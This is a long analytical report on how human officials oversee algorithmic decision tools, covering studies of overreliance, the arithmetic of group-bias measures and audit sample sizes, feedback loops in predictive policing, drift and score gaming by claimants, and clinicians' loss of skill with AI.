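Overseers seem to want information about an AI's strengths and weaknesses. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which four groups of people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They were more positive about using information on the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find undeserved points, and about concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops did not establish whether these strategies catch more errors. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and others in which explaining an AI's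 weaknesses improved performance, but the task was to control a changing system rather than to judge files.

### Warnings, feedback and practice

A general warning that the algorithm can make mistakes does not show an official how to recognise one. The programmers who checked an AI agent's code missed most silent defects despite a warning, and did better after feedback on their own mistakes.

Berger and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the 74 studies from the earlier meta-analysis. Only 10 of these told participants the right answer after each case. The reanalysis measures how far people with AI advice did better or worse than the stronger of the two alone, in standard deviations:

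| Studies that gave explanations | Average result | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Feedback could let people test an algorithm's explanations. If an official sees that a claimant's address raised the score, and then repeatedly learns that claimants flagged for their address were honest, she can work out when to distrust that reason. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

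This evidence is suggestive at best. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to a random half of its participants, so the studies that offered feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Alufaisan's participants received feedback after each of their 50 cases, and explanations still brought no clear gain. One possible reason is that whether someone reoffends depends largely on events that are not in the data, so even repeated feedback may not reveal a pattern in the AI's errors. Errors with a regular cause, such as a chatbot's misstatement of one benefit rule, should be easier to learn to spot.

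Benefit officials rarely find out whether a refused claimant was honest, so an agency would have to build practice sets from old cases that specialists have settled. The median experiment in Berger's collection had 30 cases, which would take an official five hours at ten minutes each, in addition to the specialists' time. If half the recommendations in a practice set are wrong, officials may learn to recognise errors but also to expect far too many of them.

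### Judging before seeing the score

Dutch probation officers saw the OxRec score just before giving their own judgement. An agency could instead have officials record a view before they see the score. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing because they make people think before they can accept an answer. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but demands more effort.

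Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying an AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced overreliance when people compared faces, but also made them disregard correct advice more often. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions made doctors more accurate if the doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but hardly helped if they saw them afterwards.

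Whether catching more errors is worth the extra false alarms depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. Suppose that judging first raises an overseer's catch rate from 40 to 60 percent and her false alarm rate from 4 to 10 percent, while her ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones barely changes. If all errors count equally, she will make fewer mistakes only if more than about 23 percent of recommendations are wrong. With an algorithm that is wrong 5 percent of the time, her mistakes would rise from 68 to 115 per 1,000 cases.

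Committing to an answer first does not stop people from abandoning it either. Matschak's participants all judged the car before seeing the AI's answer, and they still gave up right answers for wrong ones. Matschak and colleagues recommend recording an independent judgement first, but they did not compare this with showing the advice immediately. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent studies, reports that this research largely neglects realistic decisions. In an office with a backlog, officials may well learn to enter a quick guess to make the software show them the score.

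If officials recorded their first judgements, the agency could still measure the score's influence and, where the right answer later becomes known, check whether they were right to change their minds. The agency could ask for first judgements in a random sample of cases to limit the extra work.

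## Detecting bias between groups

An official may become very good at judging individual files and still not know that the algorithm treats one group worse than another. Group bias is a difference between two rates, and measuring a rate requires many cases.

### Measures that can disagree

A group's false-positive rate is the share of its innocent members whom the algorithm flags. It describes the algorithm, whereas the false alarm rate describes how an overseer treats correct recommendations.

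In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) call a model calibrated within a group if its probabilities match the actual outcomes in that group. For example, 60 percent of the group's members with a score of 0.60 should turn out to have committed fraud.

The disparate impact ratio divides the share of one group that gets a favourable outcome by the share of a reference group that does. It does not measure whether the algorithm was right. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) traces the usual benchmark to American hiring guidelines of 1978, which treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. EU and Spanish law set no such threshold.

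These measures can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model scores every claimant either 0.60 or 0.10 and flags those who score 0.60.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual frauds | 200 | 240 |
| Flagged | 200, including 120 frauds | 280, including 168 frauds |
| Not flagged | 800, including 80 frauds | 720, including 72 frauds |
| False-positive rate | 80 of 800 (10%) | 112 of 760 (15%) |

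The model is calibrated in both groups because, in each, 60 percent of people with the high score and 10 percent of people with the low score have committed fraud. Yet it flags honest people in group B about one and a half times as often as honest people in group A. The disparate impact ratio depends on which outcome one counts. The model lets through 72 percent of group B and 80 percent of group A without a check, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the benchmark. The same figures look much worse if one counts flags instead, because the model flags group B 1.4 times as often as group A.

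The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. If b is the share of a group that commits fraud, v the share of flagged people who are frauds, and t the share of frauds whom the model flags, then

false-positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × t

If v and t are the same in two groups but b differs, the false-positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags an honest person. The agency could lower group B's false-positive rate to 10 percent by not checking 90 of its 280 flagged members. About 54 of those 90 would be frauds, and all 90 would have the same score as people in group A whom the agency does check.

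Honest members of group B can fairly complain that they are more likely to be investigated than honest members of group A, but the agency can fairly reply that a score of 0.60 means the same thing in both groups. Someone has to decide which kind of inequality matters more before anyone can test for it.

An official who handles only flagged requests would never notice a problem in this example, because he would find fraud in 60 percent of the files from each group.

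All these measures also depend on the algorithm predicting the right thing. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Comparing the predictions with actual costs would not have revealed this. A doctor might well notice that one patient is sicker than the score indicates, but would need many patients' records to find out that this happens more often to Black patients.

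### How many cases it takes

Suppose an official does meet the people the model did not flag. He sees 100 people from each group, knows that they are all innocent, and knows which of them the model flagged. The true false-positive rates are 10 and 15 percent, so he should see about 10 flagged people from one group and 15 from the other, but the actual counts will often differ by chance. He has about a 5 percent chance of seeing the same number in both groups and about a 12 percent chance of seeing more in the group with the lower rate. In roughly one case in six, therefore, his experience would suggest that the model treats the groups equally or favours the group it actually harms.

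If he does see 10 and 15, he still cannot conclude much, because two groups with identical rates would often differ by that much. Statisticians usually want a test that wrongly reports a gap only 5 percent of the time when there is none, and that finds a real gap 80 percent of the time. The number of people this requires in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

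where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For 10 and 15 percent this gives 683, and a slightly more exact version gives 686. An official who handled thirty such cases a month, half from each group, would need nearly four years.

Most real comparisons require more people. If the rates are 10 and 12 percent, the official needs about 3,800 people per group. If the worse-treated group makes up only a tenth of the caseload, the total needed to detect the original gap rises from about 1,370 people to about 3,600. Reaching that total would take the official ten years, and the agency would probably have replaced the model by then.

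These figures also assume that somebody has established who is honest, which agencies often never do. In the example above, suppose the agency assumes that everyone it did not flag is honest, and its officials wrongly refuse 40 of the 112 honest people flagged in group B but none of the honest people flagged in group A. The agency's records then show a false-positive rate of 80 out of 880 in group A and 72 out of 792 in group B. Both are 9.1 percent, so the officials' wrongful refusals in group B have hidden the model's unequal treatment of the two groups.

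Officials often lack data on which groups people belong to, as the British benefits ministry did for most traits when it tested its model. They can try to guess people's backgrounds from their names, but wrong guesses make the gap between groups look smaller. If they guess wrong for one person in five, true rates of 10 and 15 percent look like 11 and 14 percent. To detect that smaller gap, they would need about 1,900 people per group, instead of the 686 needed if every guess were right.

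### Half a million entries in Barcelona

An organisation that keeps records of all its cases is more likely to find group bias than any one of its officials. Barcelona's public employment service, part of the city's economic development agency, Barcelona Activa, shows how much such records can reveal. When an employer submits a vacancy, an analyst translates the requirements into filters and keywords and searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The analyst then reads the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist.

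Galdón-Clavell's audit covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who looked only at these totals would have found no problem, but the shortlists showed a different pattern when the audit divided them by type of job.

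| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women were less likely than men to make the shortlist for the better-paid and full-time jobs. An analyst could hardly have noticed this from daily work. To detect the gap in the middle salary band with the test described above, the analyst would have had to keep count of about 3,000 women and 3,000 men considered for such jobs. The analysts may also have caused part of the gap.

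The audit gives p-values below 0.001 for the three lower ratios, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. The true ratio in the middle band could still be 0.80 or higher, because the measured ratio of 0.786 is very close to that benchmark. The p-values may also somewhat overstate the certainty, because the same person can appear in many entries.

The salary figures must leave out a large part of the data. Men's shortlisting rate was 11.89 percent overall but no higher than 9.45 percent in any salary band, which is possible only if many entries have no salary band and men were shortlisted at a higher rate in those entries. The overall parity in hiring is also uncertain, because the service does not systematically collect employers' decisions after they receive a shortlist.

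The data also lacked the candidate's gender in about 24 percent of records and the country of origin in 14.5 percent, and contained nothing on qualifications, skills or experience. The audit therefore could not compare women and men who were equally qualified for the same job. Candidates aged 55 and over did not appear at all, although they make up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. The service may have failed to reach them, the searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

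Results for the smallest groups require the most caution. The audit counts only 242 entries for candidates from outside the EU and reports that the service forwarded 0.077 percent of them to employers. That is about a fifth of one entry, so at least one figure must be wrong. Non-binary candidates, who account for only 285 entries, made the shortlist less than a third as often as men, but Galdón-Clavell treats this as an indication rather than a firm result.

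Even where the gap is clear, the audit could not find its cause. TalentClue's owner did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks candidates, what weight it gives to each factor, or whether anyone had tested it for fairness, so neither the auditors nor Barcelona Activa had this information. The platform lets users filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords the analysts used, or which candidates a search left out. The gap could come from the candidates' qualifications, the software, the analysts, or all three together. For the full-time jobs, the paper rules out candidates' preferences as a cause because analysts do the matching. That reason is not enough, because an analyst may have known that a candidate wanted part-time work.

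Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, which carried out the audit and sells audits. The paper concludes that agencies' systems need continuous monitoring, which independent evaluators could support. This conclusion is reasonable given the evidence, but it would also bring Eticas business. The work was part of an EU-funded research project, and the paper discloses most of the gaps in its data.

### Software that alerts the overseer

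Some researchers want software to alert officials to possible unfairness while they work on a case. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) propose such a monitor and illustrate it with an invented university, where an algorithm scores applicants for a doctoral programme on their previous university's ranking, their grades and a test result. An employee has to reject applicants who score below a threshold unless she finds something wrong with the score. Without the monitor, she would have to search every file for signs of unfairness.

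The monitor rests on the principle that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. It needs a measure of how different two applicants are, d(i, i′), and a rule f for how far their scores may differ as a result. The algorithm P passes if, for the pairs of applicants to which the test applies,

|P(i) − P(i′)| ≤ f(d(i, i′))

The software tries different inputs to find pairs that break this rule, so it does not need access to the program code. In Anna's case, it might change her address to a flat of her own and leave the rest of her form alone. If her score fell from 0.83 to 0.40 and the rule allowed a difference of only 0.10 for such a small change, the software would alert the official.

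Whether the official gets an alert depends on what the designers count as a small change. If they consider a shared house a serious difference between claimants, Anna's official gets no alert. The monitor also compares only individuals, so a model can pass this test and still have a higher false-positive rate for one group if members of that group tend to differ in the factors it uses. An alert would make Unica look again at one applicant, but she would still need totals to know whether the algorithm disadvantages a group.

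Another proposal is to alert officials when the model itself is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues analyse two versions of this. In selective abstention, the software hides an uncertain prediction and the official decides alone. In selective friction, the official sees the prediction with a yellow warning flag. Both versions measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a predicted probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

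Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the probability is 50 percent. If the agency sets the limit at 0.9, the software intervenes for probabilities between about 32 and 68 percent.

Anna's score of 0.83 has an entropy of about 0.66, so it would raise no flag, even if the model were badly calibrated for people in shared houses. Flags may also be more common for groups that appear rarely in the model's data, because models tend to be less certain about them. Members of those groups would then more often get a warning on their file, or a slower decision made without the model's help. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the yellow flag on legal grounds, but leave open whether it leads to better decisions. They worked through hypothetical cases and did not test either version on officials.

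### When overseers know that the AI discriminates

Even a perfect alert would help only if officials acted on it. In 2023, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct an AI system that they know to be discriminatory. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

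In February, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of an invested loan to pay back. Between June and August, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw twelve pairs of these applicants and picked one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The human resources professionals' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved, and the banking professionals' pay depended on how much a chosen applicant had paid back.

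The researchers trained two kinds of AI model on the applicants' results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men and Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. Of the professionals, 477 saw the generic AI's recommendations, 474 saw the fair AI's, and 460 decided without AI.

The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed separate grades for gender and nationality, such as two pluses for a man and two minuses for a woman. Bias is rarely this visible in real systems. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a bias that somebody has pointed out to them, but not whether they would have found it on their own.

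Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, though they followed neither very closely. When the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Even so, the ratings changed who they chose. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led participants to choose Italians less often.

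The result for nationality is firmer than the result for gender. In the full study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the generic AI's grades for nationality clearly moved choices towards Germans, but its grades for gender had only a marginal effect. The study's main analysis also describes the gender effect as less discrimination against men, whereas the conference paper made the stronger claim of new discrimination against women.

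After the task, participants who had used the discriminatory AI did not rate it significantly less fair than participants who had used the fair AI rated theirs. Some may have skimmed the explanation, but many probably saw no fault to correct, since only 17 percent had said before the task that an applicant's gender was irrelevant to them, and 10 percent had said so about nationality.

The researchers interviewed thirteen volunteers from the experiment. Most saw it as their job to represent their employer, and several said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company policy. One German banker said, "a bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had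 been right. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the 1,411 participants, but their answers offer a plausible reason why knowing about a bias did not lead people to resist it.

Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices. Those who had said they preferred Italians chose Italians more often, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. But these preferences had about the same influence without AI, so the AI did not make people discriminate more precisely, which some researchers had feared it would.

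Participants would have earned more by following either AI. In banking, the applicants they chose with the generic AI paid back about 110 points on average, compared with 120 for the applicants it recommended. Those they chose without AI paid back 109, no better than a random choice. The AI's advantage is probably inflated, because the researchers had trained it on the same applicants. Still, people who cannot tell good applicants from bad ones have little basis for overriding a recommendation, whether or not it is biased.

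EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for overseers with no particular reason to prevent discrimination. Participants earned money for picking people who performed well and nothing for treating groups equally. An agency might get a better result if it told its officials to disregard gender and checked whether they did, but the experiment did not test this.

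### Reducing a disparity without detecting it

Call screeners in Allegheny County seem to have done better than the professionals in the Commission's experiment. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) covers the two years after the county introduced its risk score for families reported to child protection. If the county had relied on the score alone, the share of children whose families were investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With screeners making the decisions, the difference was 9 points, somewhat smaller than before the score was introduced.

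Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed the staff, and found that screeners considered everything they knew about a report and adjusted for what the algorithm could not take into account. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary from a research group involved in the study, gives the example of a worker who looked at parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker considered a prison sentence from ten years ago irrelevant. If Black parents in the county are more likely to have an old conviction on record, ignoring old convictions reduces the racial gap, even if the worker never thinks about race. According to GroupLens, staff reduced the disparity "whether they acted intentionally or not".

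A disparity can therefore shrink without anyone detecting it or exercising good judgement. Suppose an algorithm recommends investigating 60 percent of Black families and 40 percent of white families. If screeners follow it in half of all cases and decide the rest by a lottery that selects 45 percent of families, they will investigate 52.5 percent of Black families and 42.5 percent of white families. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 10, about as much as in Allegheny County.

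The real screeners' decisions on families with wrongly low scores suggest that they did better than a lottery. But the size of the reduction is not evidence of their skill, and it does not show whether the remaining 9 points are unjustified. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a higher rate of investigation may be appropriate where more children are in danger. The algorithm also predicted its own target outcomes better than the screeners did. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the screeners having a different goal, which is plausible because screeners have to judge whether a child is safe now rather than whether someone will report the family again.

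Officials can narrow a gap between groups in one setting and widen it in another without knowing it. Cheng and colleagues contrast their result with Albright's research on bail, which suggested that judges made outcomes more unequal when they departed from an algorithm's recommendations. Relative to white defendants, Black defendants had to pay bail, rather than go free without it, more often than they would have if the judges had followed the algorithm. The gap was also larger than it had been before the algorithm was introduced. Neither the judges nor the screeners could have worked out from their own cases whether they were widening or narrowing the overall gap.

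Allegheny County commissioned an evaluation that used the same two years of data. According to Cheng and colleagues, it found that the tool had reduced the racial gap in investigations but might have widened the racial gap in accuracy. Even a screener who had kept track of how many Black and white families she investigated would have seen only the smaller gap in investigations, and would have missed any widening of the gap in accuracy.

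## Detecting unintended effects over time

A screener in Allegheny County could have counted the families she investigated. Other effects of an algorithm are harder to detect, because they depend on cases that nobody looked at or build up over years while each recommendation still looks normal.

### Two districts with the same fraud rate

Suppose an agency checks 100 claims a month in two districts, North and South. In each district, one claim in ten is fraudulent, but past checks found 60 frauds in North and 40 in South, perhaps because officials used to visit North more often. The agency now uses these records to decide where to check.

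Suppose an agency makes 100 fraud checks a month across two districts, North and South, and one check in ten finds fraud in each district. North has 60% of the past finds. If the agency divides its checks in proportion to past finds, it sends 60 to North and 40 to South. It can then expect to find six frauds in North and four in South, so the expected split stays at 60 to 40. If it sends all its checks to the district with more past finds, North gains about ten finds a month and South gains none.

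| | Finds in North | Finds in South |
|---|---|---|
| Records at the start | 60 | 40 |
| After ten months, checks in proportion to finds | about 120 | about 80 |
| After ten months, all checks in the leading district | about 160 | 40 |
| 100 random checks in each district | about 10 | about 10 |

Under either rule, officials find fraud in a normal 10 percent of the claims they check, so they see nothing suspicious in their daily work. Random checks reveal the true fraud rates, and fewer are needed when the records are more distorted. If South had only a quarter of North's fraud rate, 100 random checks there would find two or three frauds, so finding ten would be strong evidence against the records. Officials would need about 1,100 checks in each district to show that a recorded 60 to 40 split is misleading.

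With proportional checks, the agency may already have the evidence. If officials pick claims at random within each district, dividing the number of cases found by the number of checks gives 10 percent in both districts. But this works only if the agency also recorded the checks that found nothing.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of loop in software that decides where police patrol. It represents the records as an urn with a red ball for each crime previously discovered in one district and a black ball for each in the other. Every day, an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If he discovers a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour. When both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends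 only on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the red share ends up between about 50 and 70 percent in 95 out of 100 runs, and the police never learn that the districts have the same crime rate.

If one district has a crime rate of 10 percent and the other 11 percent, all patrols eventually go to the second. This result describes the very long run. In percentage terms, each district's records grow at a speed proportional to its crime rate, so if North has the lower rate and the records start at 60 and 40,

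South's finds / 40 = (North's finds / 60)^1.1

South would catch up when each district had about 3,460 finds. At ten finds a month, that would take more than fifty years, and South would start to pull ahead only after that.

The feedback loop speeds up when crime rates differ more, police find more crime, or the software discards old records. All three conditions held in Ensign and colleagues' simulation based on drug crime in Oakland. The records started with 609 incidents in the busiest district and 7 in another, although estimated drug use differed only by a factor of about 1.6. The busiest district should have received 61 percent of patrols but ended up with all of them.

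Crimes that residents report can weaken the feedback loop, because people report them whether or not the police are nearby. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the busiest Oakland district about 66 percent of patrols instead of 61. This distortion is modest, but the formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

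They also propose a correction that does not require access to the software's inner workings. If 90 percent of patrols go to one district, the police discard 90 percent of the crimes they discover there before updating the records, and 10 percent of those they discover in the other. In the example with proportional checks, the agency would keep 40 percent of North's six finds and 60 percent of South's four, which is 2.4 in each. The correction worked in simulations, but nobody tested it on a real police force. It cannot help an agency that has stopped checking South altogether, because there are no finds from South to keep.

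### Outcomes that nobody recorded

South is an extreme case of selective labels, because an agency that stops checking there learns nothing more about it. Even where an agency does check some cases, a high success rate among them does not show how many frauds it missed. Suppose Anna's agency receives 1,000 requests, checks the 100 that its model flags and finds 60 frauds, a success rate of 60 percent. It pays the other 900 without a check, so the model may have caught most of the frauds or only a few.

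To find out, the agency could check a random 90 of the 900. If three turned out to be frauds, the best estimate would be 30 missed frauds in all, meaning the model had caught 60 of the 90 frauds. But with a sample this small, the true number of missed frauds could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 85, so the model may have caught nine in ten frauds or only four in ten.

The success rate can rise while the results get worse. If the agency raises its threshold, it checks only the most suspicious requests, and a larger share of those will be fraudulent. Frauds just below the new threshold go unrecorded because nobody checks those requests any more.

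Some missing outcomes are harder to discover than whether someone committed fraud. An employer can learn how rejected applicants would have performed only by hiring some of them, and nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

### When the people change

A model trained on last year's claimants may be wrong about this year's, a problem known as drift. Suppose a factory closes and hundreds of its workers, who have never claimed before, move into shared houses to save money. Their forms look like those of earlier fraudsters, so the model gives them high risk scores, but most of them are honest. The model has not changed, so an engineer who tested it on the old data would find it as accurate as before.

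A sudden change of this kind may be obvious to the official who interviews the workers, but a slow one is much harder to notice. If the share of frauds among flagged requests falls from 60 to 48 percent over a year, an official who handles twenty of them a month will find about ten frauds a month instead of twelve. Her monthly count often varies by two or more by chance. A data team with 2,000 flagged requests a month would notice the decline within a few months, because chance moves its monthly rate by only about one percentage point. The team would still miss any drift among the people the model does not flag, unless the agency checked some of them.

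*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, discusses a model that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without staff noticing its poor accuracy. In an outside test, the model scored 0.63 on a scale where chance scores 0.5. Sánchez concludes that clinicians can recognise a prediction that plainly doesn't fit the patient in front of them, but that routine use did not reveal the decline in accuracy across patients as a group. The score alone does not prove a decline, since the model may never have worked well at the hospital that tested it.

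People may also change their behaviour because of the score. If people learn that shared addresses attract checks, a fraudster can give a different address, while an honest tenant like Anna still gives the real one. A shared address then becomes a sign of honesty, but the model still treats it as a sign of fraud. Officials can game a score too, as a Polish counsellor could have done by choosing a different answer on the questionnaire.

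Gaming is rarely visible in a single form, because a false answer looks like any other. A data team could look for sudden changes in how often people give a particular answer, or for an unusual number of scores just below the threshold. Neither pattern proves gaming, since a new form or a real change in people's circumstances can have the same effect. Comparing a sample of answers with an independent source, such as tenancy records, would help to distinguish gaming from these other causes.

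### Shortages and shifted burdens

An algorithm's effects can change even if its scores and the people it scores stay the same. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines what happens when the budget shrinks at an agency that ranks people by priority. It compares strict ranking, in which the agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, with a weighted system that reserves a share of places for each category.

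In an invented example of strict ranking, groups X and Y each have 1,000 members who need housing. The top category contains 200 people from X and 100 from Y, and everyone else has an equal chance of getting the remaining housing.

| Places available | Housed in X | Housed in Y | Gap | X's chance divided by Y's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 1.09 |
| 300 | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 2 |
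| 150 | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 2 |

The gap in percentage points is the same with 1,150 places as with 150, but with 150 places a member of X is twice as likely to get one. A caseworker who applies the ranking correctly in every case would not notice this, nor would a manager who monitors only the percentage-point gap. To notice it, someone has to calculate each group's chance of getting a place whenever the budget changes.

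Moon and Guha apply their model to October 2024 shelter data from a large North American city, assuming that families get priority over single adults. Refugees are more likely than others to be in families. If there is housing for only 5 percent of the shelter population, 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of non-refugees get it under strict ranking, so refugees' chances are about 26 percent higher. With 70 percent of places reserved for families and 30 percent for single adults, the difference falls to 13 percent.

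The paper shows mathematically that a shortage can widen relative gaps even if officials treat everyone within a category equally. Moon and Guha call these gaps potentially "explosive", but the gaps become very large only if one group is almost absent from the top category. Once there are too few places even for the top category, further cuts leave the ratio unchanged, as the last two rows of the table show. Moon and Guha chose the 70 and 30 percent weights arbitrarily, modelled a single round of allocation and did not test a tool in use. They also argue that people in need experience the ratio more than the gap in points, which is plausible, but they did not ask any shelter residents. Their calculations cannot establish whether a gap is unfair, because that depends on whether families should come first.

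Algorithms can also move work from one group to another. Suppose a tool saves officials five minutes on each of 1,000 claims, or about 83 hours. It also flags 100 claimants, who each spend two hours collecting documents and waiting on the phone. The agency would record a saving of 83 hours, although claimants had lost 200. The work may also move to other staff, such as those who answer complaints. An agency would notice this only if it measured time, repeat calls and abandoned claims for everyone involved, before and after it introduced the tool.

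### Looking for hazards in advance

An agency can also try to work out how harm might arise before it happens. de Troya and colleagues did this for the Dutch city's welfare tool using a method from industrial safety called System-Theoretic Process Analysis:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as a wrongful refusal of benefits.
2. Map who controls what, and what feedback they receive.
3. Identify actions that could be unsafe, such as a caseworker accepting a wrong recommendation.
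4. Work out how these actions could lead to a loss.

The researchers drew a first map from the city's algorithm register and other public documents. Six people then corrected and extended it. Two civil society staff asked what the tool's incident reports contained and whether the risk assessments applied to the current version. Two municipal employees added the political bodies that approve such systems. Two ombudsman employees added the least to the map, but one suggested that the tool might rely on out-of-date data about citizens.

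In a scenario based on this suggestion, a government database contains an old record, so the tool correctly applies the law to the wrong facts. The caseworker trusts the tool because it "implements the law", and refuses the benefit. The citizen's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody compares complaints across caseworkers, each one looks like an isolated mistake and the developer never learns of a pattern.

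The scenario is hypothetical, but the city's own documents make parts of it credible. The register disclosed only that the city had assessed the tool's effect on fundamental rights. The researchers obtained the assessment and found that the city did not track error rates. When asked about errors, the city had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, which nobody can verify without a count.

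The exercise did not show that the tool had harmed anyone, and the researchers found no evidence in the assessment that it had violated fundamental rights. They did not involve caseworkers, developers or benefit claimants, who might have pointed out other hazards or explained why some of those identified were unlikely.

### When the overseer changes

An official who has used an algorithm for years may be less able to check it than when she started. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own finding that people who received direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more, which made them worse at noticing even obvious errors later. He is probably referring to *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024), which compared chatbots that gave instructions, answers or both. The 2026 article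 gives no figures, so it gives little idea of the effect's size.

Other research compares how people perform with AI and without it. According to MIT Media Lab, a chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) also tested people without help on new examples, and found no lasting improvement in their ability to spot misinformation. This is different from losing a skill, but an agency that expects its staff to learn from a tool's answers could be disappointed.

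The best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. One study in Sánchez's review measured how often doctors working without AI found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate was 28.4 percent before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. Sánchez treats the drop as a warning sign, not proof, because other things may also have changed.

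A later Norwegian trial did not find such a loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
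|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. The trial was large enough to make a loss as big as the one in the earlier study unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also did not count growths under 5 millimetres, so they would not have seen it if doctors had become worse at finding them. This matters because, in an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, much of the benefit of AI came from finding adenomas of 5 millimetres or less.

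These studies suggest that using AI may erode people's skills, but not inevitably. The results may not carry over to officials who review scores, because finding a growth unaided differs from noticing that advice is wrong. An agency could check whether its staff are losing skill by occasionally having them decide cases without the tool and comparing the results with their performance before it introduced the tool, if it measured that.

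### What each side notices first

Front-line staff and data teams tend to notice different signs of these effects.

| Effect | Front-line staff may first notice | Data team may first notice |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | That they never visit some areas any more | Checks concentrating in one area while success rates stay equal |
| Drift | A new kind of claimant whom the score does not fit | A slow fall in accuracy |
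| Gaming | Rehearsed answers, or colleagues' workarounds | Scores bunching just below the threshold |
| Shifted burden | Angry callers, extra paperwork, people giving up | Longer waiting times or more repeat claims |
| Loss of skill | New colleagues who cannot explain a decision without the tool | Falling accuracy in cases decided without the tool |

Staff do better than the data team when the important fact is missing from the data, such as a factory closure that has not yet affected the figures, and they are more likely to know why something is happening. The data team is better at detecting changes that are too small or too slow to stand out in one person's caseload, but it can only count what somebody has recorded.

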